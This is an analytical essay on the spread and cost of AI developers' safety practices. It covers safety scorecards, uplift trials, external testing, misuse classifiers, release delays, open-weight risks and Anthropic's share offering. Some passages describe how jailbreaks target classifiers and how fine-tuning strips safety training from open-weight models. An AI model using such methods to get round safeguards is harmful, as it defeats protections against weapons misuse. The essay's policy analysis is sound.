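The risk assessment domain is a better measure of how well companies carry out their practices, because it grades tests on actual models instead of promises. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B in December 2025 to a C+ in July 2026. The reviewers noted that no company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model under review. Such a trial compares people who attempt a dangerous task with the model's help to people who attempt it without. Anthropic had run two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 but relied on other kinds of tests for Opus 4.7. The index found no mention of a randomised trial at OpenAI since GPT-5. Uplift trials need human participants and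 take time, and with new models released so quickly, the leading companies seem to have stopped running one for every model.

External testing has held up better. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all let outsiders test their flagship models before release, while Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no such tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage, tested models for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Specialist testers like Apollo should make adoption easier because new clients do not have to build the tests themselves.

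But the quality of this testing varies. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported giving testers at most two to three weeks of continuous access. Meta's testers finished before the company put its model into broad internal use, but OpenAI's finished after. Google DeepMind summarises its testers' findings itself and has the final say on what appears. The index found no mention of independent experts checking any of the nine companies' own safety evaluations.

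SaferAI, a research nonprofit, rates only the frameworks. Its ratings cover how well a company identifies risks, turns its risk tolerance into measurable thresholds, reduces the risks and makes someone responsible for them. The Future of Life Institute based its own framework grades on SaferAI's indicators and evidence, though the institute's reviewers did the scoring. Agreement between the two scorecards would therefore be weaker confirmation than agreement between fully independent ones.

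The third scorecard, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their data, models and products. The average score was 41, down 17 points from 2024 but 4 points above 2023. Part of the fall since 2024 is because Stanford CRFM made several indicators stricter.

Other changes are harder to attribute to how the index measures transparency. In 2024, 74% of the companies that Stanford CRFM contacted agreed to submit a transparency report, but only 30% did in 2025. Anthropic was among those that stopped, so Stanford CRFM's team had to compile its information instead. Among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from the top two places in 2023 to the bottom two in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* concludes that openness depends mainly on each company's own priorities,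 not on industry-wide incentives. This is evidence against the common explanation that visible practices spread, since published information is about as visible as a practice can be.

### Where the claim fits and where it fails

The table below brings these counts together. The cost grades are rough judgements of staff time, delay and lost sales, made without regard to how far each practice has spread. Counts out of 16 refer to the White House signatories at the end of 2024, counts out of 12 to the published frameworks in December 2025, and counts out of 9 to the companies in the 2026 *AI Safety Index*.

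| Practice | Cost | Visibility | Adoption | Does the claim fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing model capabilities | Low | High | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Marking AI-made audio and images | Low to medium | High | 84% average among the 8 companies concerned | Yes |
| Safety framework | Low | High | 5 of 9 | Partly |
| Reporting safety evaluations | Low once the tests exist | High | 5 of 16 | No |
| Rewards for finding flaws in model behaviour | Low | High | 4 of 9 | Partly |
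| Publishing a whistleblower policy | Low | High | 2 of 9 | No |
| Publishing system prompts and behaviour specifications | Low | High | 1 of 9 publishes both, 2 more publish one | No |
| External testing before release | Medium | Partial | 4 of 9 | Partly |
| Independent review of safety evaluations | Medium | Partial | None found among 9 | Partly |
| Human uplift trials | High | Partial | None found for 9 flagship models | Yes |
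| Conditions for halting development | Low to write, high to carry out | High on paper | 8 of 12, but 4 leading developers have weakened their pledges | Yes |
| Restricted release | High | High | OpenAI and Anthropic, for some models | No, though the US government also intervened |
| Security of model weights | High | Low | Promised in 11 of 12, some evidence from 5 or 6 of 16 | Impossible to tell |

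Practices that are easy to adopt have spread less than expected. A system prompt is the set of standing instructions a developer gives its model before the user types anything, and a behaviour specification describes how the model should act. Both already exist as text, so publishing them takes almost no work. Yet Anthropic is the only one of the nine companies that publishes both. OpenAI publishes a behaviour specification, and xAI publishes some of its system prompts. Whistleblower policies are just as easy to publish, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have done so.

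Companies scored low on the commitment to reward people who find flaws. This surprised Wang and colleagues, because a company that wants reports has good reason to advertise its rewards. The top rewards at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta run from $20,000 to $35,000, which is trivial for companies of that size. xAI's programme excludes model behaviour and safety issues, and the other four companies in the index have no public programme.

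So being easy to adopt and highly visible is not enough for a practice to spread. The easy practices that did spread all had another reason to. Descriptions of capabilities help to sell the product, watermarking had a shared technical standard, and frameworks had a summit deadline and then a legal requirement. Few customers choose a chatbot for its developer's whistleblower policy, and a published system prompt can be copied by rivals and quoted by critics. In the formula, the visibility v is close to 1 for these practices, but the reward r is small.

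The pessimistic half is better supported. Companies that used to run uplift trials have stopped, and the four leading Western developers have weakened their pledges to pause. Restricted release is the main exception.

The row for independent review may soon change. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. If independent review spreads from no developers to nearly all of them within a few months, competition will explain little of the change.

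### A missing practice or a secret one

Most of these counts are seriously flawed because they rely on public documents, so they depend both on how many companies have a practice and on how many of those publish proof of it. Suppose that 80% of companies watermark their images and 80% protect their weights well. If all the companies that watermark say so, but only a quarter of those that protect their weights describe how, the scorers would report 80% for watermarking and 20% for security.

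The common explanation is that hidden practices lag. This method records them as lagging whether they do or not, so its results would partly agree with that explanation even if it were wrong. If everything the companies published was true, the real figure for weight security could be anywhere from the White House study's 22.9% to 100%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and a company may keep quiet about its defences for security reasons. The Future of Life Institute does not grade the protection of weights, because companies rarely disclose enough about it.

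Documents can also make visible practices look better than they are. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company did something contradictory elsewhere. Meta's partnerships with child-safety groups earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that companies' official reports are truthful. Relying on documents can therefore understate hidden practices and overstate visible ones, and both errors widen the gap that the common explanation predicts.

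The same problem affects trends in the scores. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not in 2026, and its score fell by almost half. The biggest drops were in governance and information sharing, which depend heavily on a company's own answers. xAI may have become less careful, disclosed less about its practices, or both.

This objection does not apply to practices that consist of publishing something, because a company that has published nothing has not adopted them. The low counts for whistleblower policies, system prompts and reports of safety evaluations are therefore reliable, as is most of what the transparency index measures. These results count against the optimistic half of the claim. The evidence for the pessimistic half is weaker, because a company could have run an uplift trial or hardened its servers without telling anyone.

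Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published some evidence of how they protect their model weights, and Wang and colleagues infer that other companies could say more without helping thieves. A company with excellent defences would like customers and regulators to know about them, so one that says nothing is a little more likely to have weak ones. Silence is not strong evidence of weak defences, though, because attackers read the same documents and the safest policy may be to publish nothing.

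A better check would test models directly instead of relying on companies' documents. Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reports on a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. The models differed widely, and open-weight models did worst. Anyone with access to a model can run such tests, whatever its developer publishes, but the tests don't measure how well the weights are protected from theft.

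Break-ins and leaks provide some evidence of how well a company's security works in practice. The Future of Life Institute's evidence includes a DeepSeek database of more than a million records that outside researchers found open to the internet, and the theft of 450 repositories of source code and training data from Mistral. Both companies received failing grades overall, which suggests that the documents used for grading were not entirely misleading. But two incidents are a small sample, and they include only failures that somebody noticed. A skilled thief might copy a model's weights without leaving a trace, and the company's score would stay the same.

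## What safety practices cost the developer

The cost grades so far have been only low, medium or high. But some practices have measured costs, and rough arithmetic can rank most of the others.

| Kind of cost | How to measure it | One-off or recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and latency | Extra computation per answer, extra seconds before it appears | Recurs with every answer, although building the filter is mostly a one-off |
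| Wrongly refused requests | Share of harmless requests blocked in a sample of real traffic | Recurs, but falls as filters improve |
| Staff and evaluation time | Hours worked and fees paid | Designing a test is mostly a one-off, running it recurs with each model |
| Slower research | Capability gained per month with and without the practice | Recurs for as long as the practice lasts |
| Delayed release | Days between a model being ready and going on sale | Once per model |
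| Lost contracts | Value of deals that customers cancel or give to a rival because of the practice | Once per deal, but the customer may not come back |

In the formula, computing power and staff time are part of c, the direct cost. Refusals, late releases and lost contracts are mostly part of k, the business that goes to rivals, because a customer who dislikes a precaution can escape it only if another developer doesn't take it. Slower research adds to both, because the developer wastes salaries and computing time whatever its rivals do, but falls behind only if they don't slow down too.

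Slower research is probably the hardest of these to measure. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR looked for the opposite effect, a speed-up caused by AI. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. If evaluators with unusually good access can't narrow the range further, nobody is likely to notice a 10% slowdown caused by a security rule.

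### How a misuse filter became cheap

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are the best-documented case of a safety practice whose cost has fallen. They are AI models that monitor conversations with Claude and block help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Their main purpose is to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version of its classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is only 19 extra refusals, so the figure is imprecise.

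*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic cut the computing cost. The new system first checks all traffic with a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model has already computed while writing its answer. In the paper's worked example, which uses one of Google's open-weight models, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each token (a word or part of a word), while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or about 20,000 times as many. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block the answer.

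| System | Computing cost (older filters = 100) | Requests refused | Serious vulnerabilities found per million attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older filters | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One larger classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

If the older filters in this comparison added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, as the original version did, the newest filters add about 0.8%. For every $1 billion a developer spends on running its models, the cost of filtering would drop from $237 million to about $8 million. Anthropic also made the system harder to break while reducing its cost.

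Refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.05%, going by Cunningham and colleagues' own measurement of the older filters on production traffic. They instead compare the new rate with the 0.38% from 2025, which makes the improvement look larger. The system that is cheapest to run also refuses more requests than the two before it. Refusals probably affect some customers more than others, because the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A company doing drug research might therefore leave over the filter, even if most customers never notice it.

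Developing the system took a lot of skilled work. The paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and outsiders spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final version, close to a year's work for one person. A rival would still have to train and test a probe on its own model but could skip much of the research because Anthropic has published the method.

### Evaluation, audits and legal compliance

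On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture, a consulting firm, would provide it with embedded evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that each company is committing at least $1 billion over five years, but Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says only that each "expects to invest" that much in building capacity.

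Anthropic's share comes to $200 million a year if spread evenly. The quarterly figures in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or $44 billion at an annual rate. The evaluation money is about 0.45% of that. Anthropic would spend $50 million on the partnership per quarter, or about 0.3% of its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. Price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue that quarter by about $600 million, twelve times as much.

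The pledge leaves out part of the cost of embedded evaluation, because Anthropic's staff will also spend hours answering evaluators' questions. Some of the money may also build capacity that other developers later use. Accenture's $1 billion, by contrast, is an investment in a service it can sell. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work but thinks pooled or government funding would be better. If every developer had to contribute, pooled funding would also remove a competitive disadvantage, because a company could no longer save money by refusing to be evaluated.

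A developer that insists on outside testing before release may have to wait for testers as well as pay them, because money doesn't immediately produce more evaluators. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its limited capacity may lead it to measure some models late or skip them.

Outside evaluation also puts trade secrets at risk. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research. Its stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Redaction protects the company's lead, but the public sees less of the evaluation, so the company benefits less from having allowed it.

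Audits and legal compliance are harder to price. If a developer needed fifty lawyers, engineers and auditors at $500,000 each per year, it would spend $25 million a year. That is 0.06% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, but 5% for a developer with $500 million in revenue. Much of this spending depends on the number of models and legal duties, not the number of customers, so a precaution that is trivial for a large developer can be a serious expense for a small one trying to copy it.

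The same kind of estimate may explain why developers have stopped running human uplift trials on their flagship models. Paying 100 participants $5,000 each and ten staff for three months would cost less than $2 million, a small sum for a leading developer. The trial becomes expensive only if the developer has to delay the model's release until the results are in.

### What a delay costs

A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizons of frontier models double about every 3.6 months on METR's largely software-based tasks. If a developer stands still for t months while its rivals keep to this trend, their lead at the end is

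lead = 2^(t/3.6) − 1

If a developer makes no progress during a delay, rivals end up about 21% ahead after one month and 78% ahead after three. But developers that hold back a finished model for testing usually have other people working on the next one. If three-quarters of the research continues, a three-month delay sets the developer back only about three weeks.

| Delay | Rivals' lead in research if the developer's work stops | Rivals' lead if three-quarters of the work continues |
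|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 9% | 2% |
| 1 month | 21% | 5% |
| 6 weeks | 30% | 7% |
| 3 months | 78% | 16% |

The three-quarters figure is invented, and the true share depends on what the company delays. Mowshowitz reports METR's view that AI itself is probably responsible for most of the speed-up at Anthropic. A developer that withholds a new model from customers but lets its own researchers use it would keep much of that speed-up. One that delays training, as Anthropic announced on 30 November, doesn't have the new model, so its loss should be closer to the figure in the middle column.

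If a developer tests every model for three months before release, its customers always get models that are three months old, however fast its research goes. Continued research keeps this delay from growing but doesn't eliminate it.

The calculation also depends on METR's trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed that trend to allow for failed human attempts and uncertain estimates of how long the tasks take people. One kind of error could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The formula uses only the doubling time, and a 10% error in it would put the lead after three months between 69% and 90%. The reanalysis could not test for one bias that might matter more, which would arise if METR had recruited more skilled people for its harder tasks.

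A more serious doubt is whether a lead on METR's tasks means a lead in useful work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts extrapolated from METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the forecast horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. If useful capability took twice as long to double as METR's measure, rivals would be about 33% ahead after three months, rather than 78%.

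These percentages don't measure revenue lost to delay, but Anthropic's growth gives a rough upper estimate. Its revenue rose from $11.6 billion in the second quarter to $17 billion in the third, or about 14% a month. If that growth had come a month later, third-quarter revenue would have been about $2 billion lower. This overstates the loss from most delays, because customers also find new uses for the models they already have. Still, $2 billion would cover ten years of the evaluation pledge, and three days of delay would lose as much revenue as a year of embedded evaluation costs. Waiting for an evaluator can therefore easily cost more than the evaluator's fee.

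A developer that delays a release may keep its existing customers. *Anthropic* (2026), by the investment-data company PitchBook, estimates that a lead on benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months, while the cost of switching suppliers lasts. Its example is Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which customers have built into their systems for testing and releasing software. They are unlikely to remove it just because a rival's model is better for a month. But new customers who choose a rival during the delay will be just as slow to switch.

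A delay also sets a developer further back as AI development accelerates. With a doubling time of seven months, a three-month standstill would leave rivals 35% ahead. With a doubling time of two months, it would leave them 183% ahead. Engineers can make a filter cheaper, but they can't shorten a three-month wait without changing the precaution itself.

### The practices in order of cost

The ranking below is for a developer with revenue of $44 billion a year that spends $10 billion a year running its models. The $10 billion is an assumption, but it is not too high for a company like Anthropic, which had operating expenses of $17.5 billion in the third quarter alone.

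| Practice, cheapest first | Approximate cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing a framework, whistleblower policy or system prompt | Under $5 million a year | Estimate |
| Legal compliance and audits | $25 million a year | Estimate, from fifty staff |
| Newest misuse filters on all traffic | $100 million a year, about a fifth of it from refusals | Estimate, from measured rates |
| Embedded evaluators | At least $200 million a year | Anthropic's stated expectation |
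| Strict security for model weights | Unknown, and it also slows research | Position is a guess |
| Original misuse filters on all traffic | $2.4 billion a year, before refusals | Estimate, from measured overhead |
| One-month slip in the whole release schedule | Up to $2 billion a quarter until the company catches up | Estimate |
| Pause of several months | Several times as much | Estimate |

The estimated cost of refusals assumes that revenue falls in proportion to blocked requests, so it would be too low if refusals drive away whole companies. The table has no row for contracts lost over restrictions on how customers may use a model, because that cost depends on the customer and could be anything from nothing to a major account.

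In about a year, the misuse filters went from costing roughly as much as a delay to costing less than the evaluators. A ranking made in early 2025 would have put them among the practices that competition was least likely to spread. Any explanation based on cost therefore has to use the cost at the time each developer was deciding. The order of the most expensive practices may change again if someone finds a cheaper way to secure model weights.

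Delaying new models would cost developers money even if they all delayed together, because they would earn the revenue later.

### The argument that safety pays for itself

Some people object that this accounting leaves out the benefits to the developer. They argue that safety work finds faults, and that businesses pay more for models that don't leak their data or damage their systems. AEI's argument about alignment tools and Tsoy's model of competing travel agencies both lend support to this objection.

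The money involved makes the objection plausible for evaluation. To recover $200 million a year, Anthropic would need about 0.45% more revenue if the extra sales cost nothing to serve. At the 15% adjusted operating margin Nolan gives, it would need about $1.3 billion in extra sales, or 3% of annualised revenue. The true figure is probably between these two, and winning or keeping a few large corporate customers might be enough.

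It is much harder to show that safety work wins a developer customers. Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, according to Reuters, but Accenture sells evaluations, so the rise is not evidence that investors favor companies that buy them. Anthropic has the best safety grades in the industry, and its quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year, but PitchBook attributes its hold on customers to how deeply Claude Code is built into their systems. Causation could also run the other way, since a company with plenty of revenue can afford more safety work. A better test would compare contract renewals among similar customers before and after an outside evaluation, or count the bids in which the buyer required one.

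The argument also applies to some practices much better than others. A test that catches an agent deleting files helps the customer who owns the files. A filter against biological weapons gives most customers no benefit and a small chance of a wrongful refusal, and the people it protects are mostly not customers. A developer might recover the filter's cost by avoiding a lawsuit or a disaster, but this would not show up in sales. The newest filters cost so little that developers have little need to recover the expense.

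Reliability might also earn a premium only while it is scarce. If one developer has embedded evaluators and its rivals don't, cautious customers have a reason to choose it. Once every developer has them, that reason disappears, but each developer still has to pay for them. The practice still spreads, because rivals copy it to stop losing customers, but a company that foresees this will expect a smaller return from going first.

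On the cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that it is a public benefit corporation, which has to balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. This suggests that some safety precautions don't pay for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the original version of the filing plays down the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. That is odd if safety is a selling point, although a company about to sell shares has good reason to present itself as ordinary.

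Mowshowitz also concludes from the filing that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. This roughly matches the cost ranking, which separates practices that cost $200 million a year from those that cost billions. Yet a month later Amodei announced the training delay of at least six weeks without a matching promise from any rival. Either the company expects the delay to cost far less than the upper estimate, or it is willing to pay more than its prospectus suggested.

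## How a developer's business model limits its choices

Anthropic's cheap misuse filter works only because Claude runs on servers where the company can have it installed. A developer that publishes its model weights can't install a filter on the computers where other people run the model. A company's business model therefore rules out some practices regardless of cost.

A developer that sells access to its model through a programming interface can check a customer's identity when the customer opens an account. It can also filter every request and answer. If the developer finds from stored records that a customer is trying to write malware, it can close the account. If the model itself turns out to be dangerous, the developer can switch it off for everyone. All of these steps depend on requests passing through computers that the developer controls.

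### Four ways of selling access

Selling access to firms through a paid interface leaves a developer the most technical freedom, but customers may object to how it uses that freedom. Firms that handle confidential data often want the developer to store none of it. A developer that agrees can't search weeks of their requests for a pattern of misuse. Mowshowitz lists "data retention issues" with Anthropic's Fable model among the reasons the company grew more slowly in the third quarter of 2026. Firms also build products around a particular model, so withdrawing it may break their software.

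A developer's customers may also influence which dangers it writes about. Cohere sells mainly to businesses, and the risks METR lists from Cohere's framework include insecure code and illegal discrimination, which could cause problems for a business customer. The framework has no capability thresholds and doesn't cover biological weapons.

Identity checks are hard to require in a mass consumer product, because many users pay nothing and would leave if they had to upload a passport. Withdrawing a model can also be difficult. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored the older model for paying customers within days. But few consumers need help with advanced virology, so a developer can block that subject and lose little revenue.

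Cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other companies' models. The host can check customers and install filters, even for an open-weight model whose developer can do neither. But a customer it turns away can rent servers elsewhere and run the same weights without restrictions. The host's own safety framework may not cover these models. Amazon promises safeguards when tests show that "an Amazon frontier model" has crossed a threshold, but that promise doesn't extend to other companies' models on its platform.

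Governments can demand more than other customers. An agency may want to run a model on a classified network, where the developer can't monitor it, and may object to limits on its use. Anthropic rejected a condition that its models be available for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War designated the company a supply-chain risk (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

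Anthropic's lost 2025 contract with the department had a ceiling of $200 million, little more than one day's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The dispute may cost Anthropic more in business with other customers. It warned investors that these customers could delay or forgo purchases, or demand extra contractual protections. A government, unlike most customers, can therefore make a restriction expensive even for a company that barely depends on government sales.

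### What a developer gives up when it publishes the weights

An open-weight developer loses control of a model once someone downloads it. The developer can delete the model from its website, but downloaded copies keep working. The model runs on the user's computer, so the developer can't see the requests or the answers and usually doesn't know who the user is. If the developer supplies a misuse filter as a separate program, the user can choose not to run it. The developer can forbid harmful uses in a licence, but will rarely find out when someone breaks it.

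The developer can still train the model to refuse dangerous requests. But a user can undo this by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. A few hundred examples of obedient answers may be enough.

In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, about the same as a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It rated R1's safety as superior when a separate "risk control system" screened conversations. DeepSeek can run that system on its own service, but people who download R1 can skip it. DeepSeek also warned that further training could weaken the model's built-in protections.

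The developer can therefore take precautions only before release, by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, testing the model, and delaying or withholding the weights.

Filtering training data has the best experimental support. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from some models' training data. Earlier methods, which modify a finished model, had struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of biothreat-related text, and they did no worse on unrelated subjects. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation.

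These results are impressive compared with the alternatives, but the attack still took little computation. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so the largest attack needed about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, which a single modern AI chip could do in about nine hours. A state or a wealthy group could train for much longer, although the same attack on a larger model would take more computation. The filtered models could also use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or found with a search tool, so an attacker who already has the right documents might not need to retrain the model.

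Filtering is also likely to work better for some dangers than for others. Few customers will miss detailed knowledge of pathogens. But much of the text that teaches a model to find and exploit software flaws also teaches it to fix them, and programming help is one of the main things customers pay for.

A developer that tests an open-weight model has to test what an attacker could turn it into, as well as the version it plans to publish. OpenAI did this before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking. The resulting model was still weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had placed below its "High" threshold. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models. OpenAI cited these findings when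 it decided to publish the weights.

A fine-tuning test can support a decision to release a model's weights, but repeating it after release is no use. If someone finds a better fine-tuning method two years later, the developer can no longer respond. OpenAI postponed the release of its open-weight model in July 2025 to run more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, explained that weights can't be pulled back once they are out.

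Meta's framework sets its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If another company has already published an equally capable model, Meta's would no longer be unique. This reasoning is sensible for a single release, since a second such model adds less danger than the first. But if every open-weight developer reasons this way, the least cautious developer's releases determine what the rest can publish.

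### Practices against business models

| Practice | Paid interface for firms | Mass consumer product | Open weights | Cloud host of others' models | Government contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it still works after release | No, someone else trained the model | Yes, unless the agency needs the knowledge |
| Testing before release | Yes | Yes | Yes, but must allow for retraining | Yes, before offering the model | Yes |
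| Delaying or withholding a model | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the download begins | Yes, but other hosts may offer it | Yes, subject to the contract |
| Checking customers' identity | Yes | Possible, but drives users away | No | Yes | Agency known, individual users perhaps not |
| Misuse filters | Yes | Yes | Only on the developer's own service | Yes | If the agency accepts them |
| Monitoring use | Yes, within confidentiality terms | Yes, within privacy rules | No | By the host, not always the developer | Difficult on classified networks |
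| Withdrawing a model | Yes, but may break customers' software | Yes, but users complain | No | From its own platform only | Depends on who runs the model |
| Protecting weights from theft | Yes | Yes | Only before release | Yes, if the weights are closed | Partly the agency's job if it runs the model |

A "yes" in the grid means only that the developer could adopt the practice. The open-weight column has the most unqualified "no" entries. These are for the practices that let a developer correct a mistake after release, so an open-weight developer has to make the right decision before it releases a model.

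Few large developers fit a single column. Anthropic comes closest to selling only access, and its main customers are firms. OpenAI sells a consumer product and API access, and has published the weights of models it judged safe enough to release. Google sells access to Gemini, publishes the weights of its smaller Gemma models and hosts other companies' models. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its Qwen models but withheld those of its 2025 flagship, Qwen3-Max. A company can choose a different column for each model, so its business model limits it less rigidly than it first appears to.

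DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which still had no safety framework in June 2026, have published little about how they make this choice. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that releases open-weight models, published a risk management framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in July 2025. A developer that releases open weights can still write a framework, because it still has to make several of the decisions in the grid. Meta wrote one while it was publishing the weights of its best models.

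### What Anthropic told its investors

Selling shares can limit a developer as much as selling models does, because shareholders may object to precautions that reduce revenue. Anthropic's public offering in November 2026 is the clearest case so far. On the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the shares were sold, Anthropic describes its structure as consistent with a commitment to AI safety.

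Anthropic also warned investors that precautions could cost them money. It assesses case by case whether to develop and release models, and may therefore delay a release, restrict access or withhold a model from general use (Sharma, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*). Its stance on safety may also attract "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). Nolan notes that Anthropic tells investors AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic incident.

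Companies list every risk they can think of in these documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic expects to give up much revenue. The warnings do make it harder for shareholders to complain later that nobody told them. However, Mowshowitz reads another passage as saying that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. A company that has told investors this will find it hard to justify a long pause in AI research to them.

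Anthropic's corporate structure gives its leaders considerable protection from shareholders. Its seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company, can generally elect and remove a majority of the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that once most of the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover harder.

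The trust has less power than the word "majority" suggests. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, it elected four of the seven directors before the offering, although one of those seats was vacant. Under the new arrangement, it elects three, and other shareholders, dominated by the founders, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* that appointing or removing that director requires the consent of a board committee that the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

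Outside shareholders would struggle to enforce the trust's terms. Sharma explains that they would need to hold at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and throughout any lawsuit. At the expected pre-offering valuation of $1.5 trillion that KSL reports, such a stake might cost around $100 billion.

Anthropic's management makes ordinary release decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the safety policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other companies' models, the board and the trust must both approve. This structure lets the founders put safety ahead of profit but gives others little power to make them do so.

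OpenAI's arrangement is nearly the reverse on paper. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes a Safety and Security Committee with explicit authority to halt a release even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Otherwise, the chief executive or a delegate decides. The committee is part of the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. Its chair sits only on the foundation's board, but many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's. The power to block releases makes the committee a stronger check than Anthropic's, if its members are willing to use that power against a business they also help to run.

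A lack of money, at least, should not prevent Anthropic from pausing for a few months. In its offering, Anthropic itself sold about 956 million shares at $83 each, raising $79.4 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). Mowshowitz puts its cash before the offering at $131 billion. Sharma suggests that boards should check whether their companies could survive a 90-day delay. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, three months without revenue would use about 8% of the combined $210 billion.

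A long slowdown would probably be harder for Anthropic because of its computing contracts. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company has $895.4 billion of computing commitments. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The payments will be spread over many years and Anthropic might renegotiate some of them, but it made these commitments expecting rapid growth. The contracts probably limit its choices more than its shareholders do.

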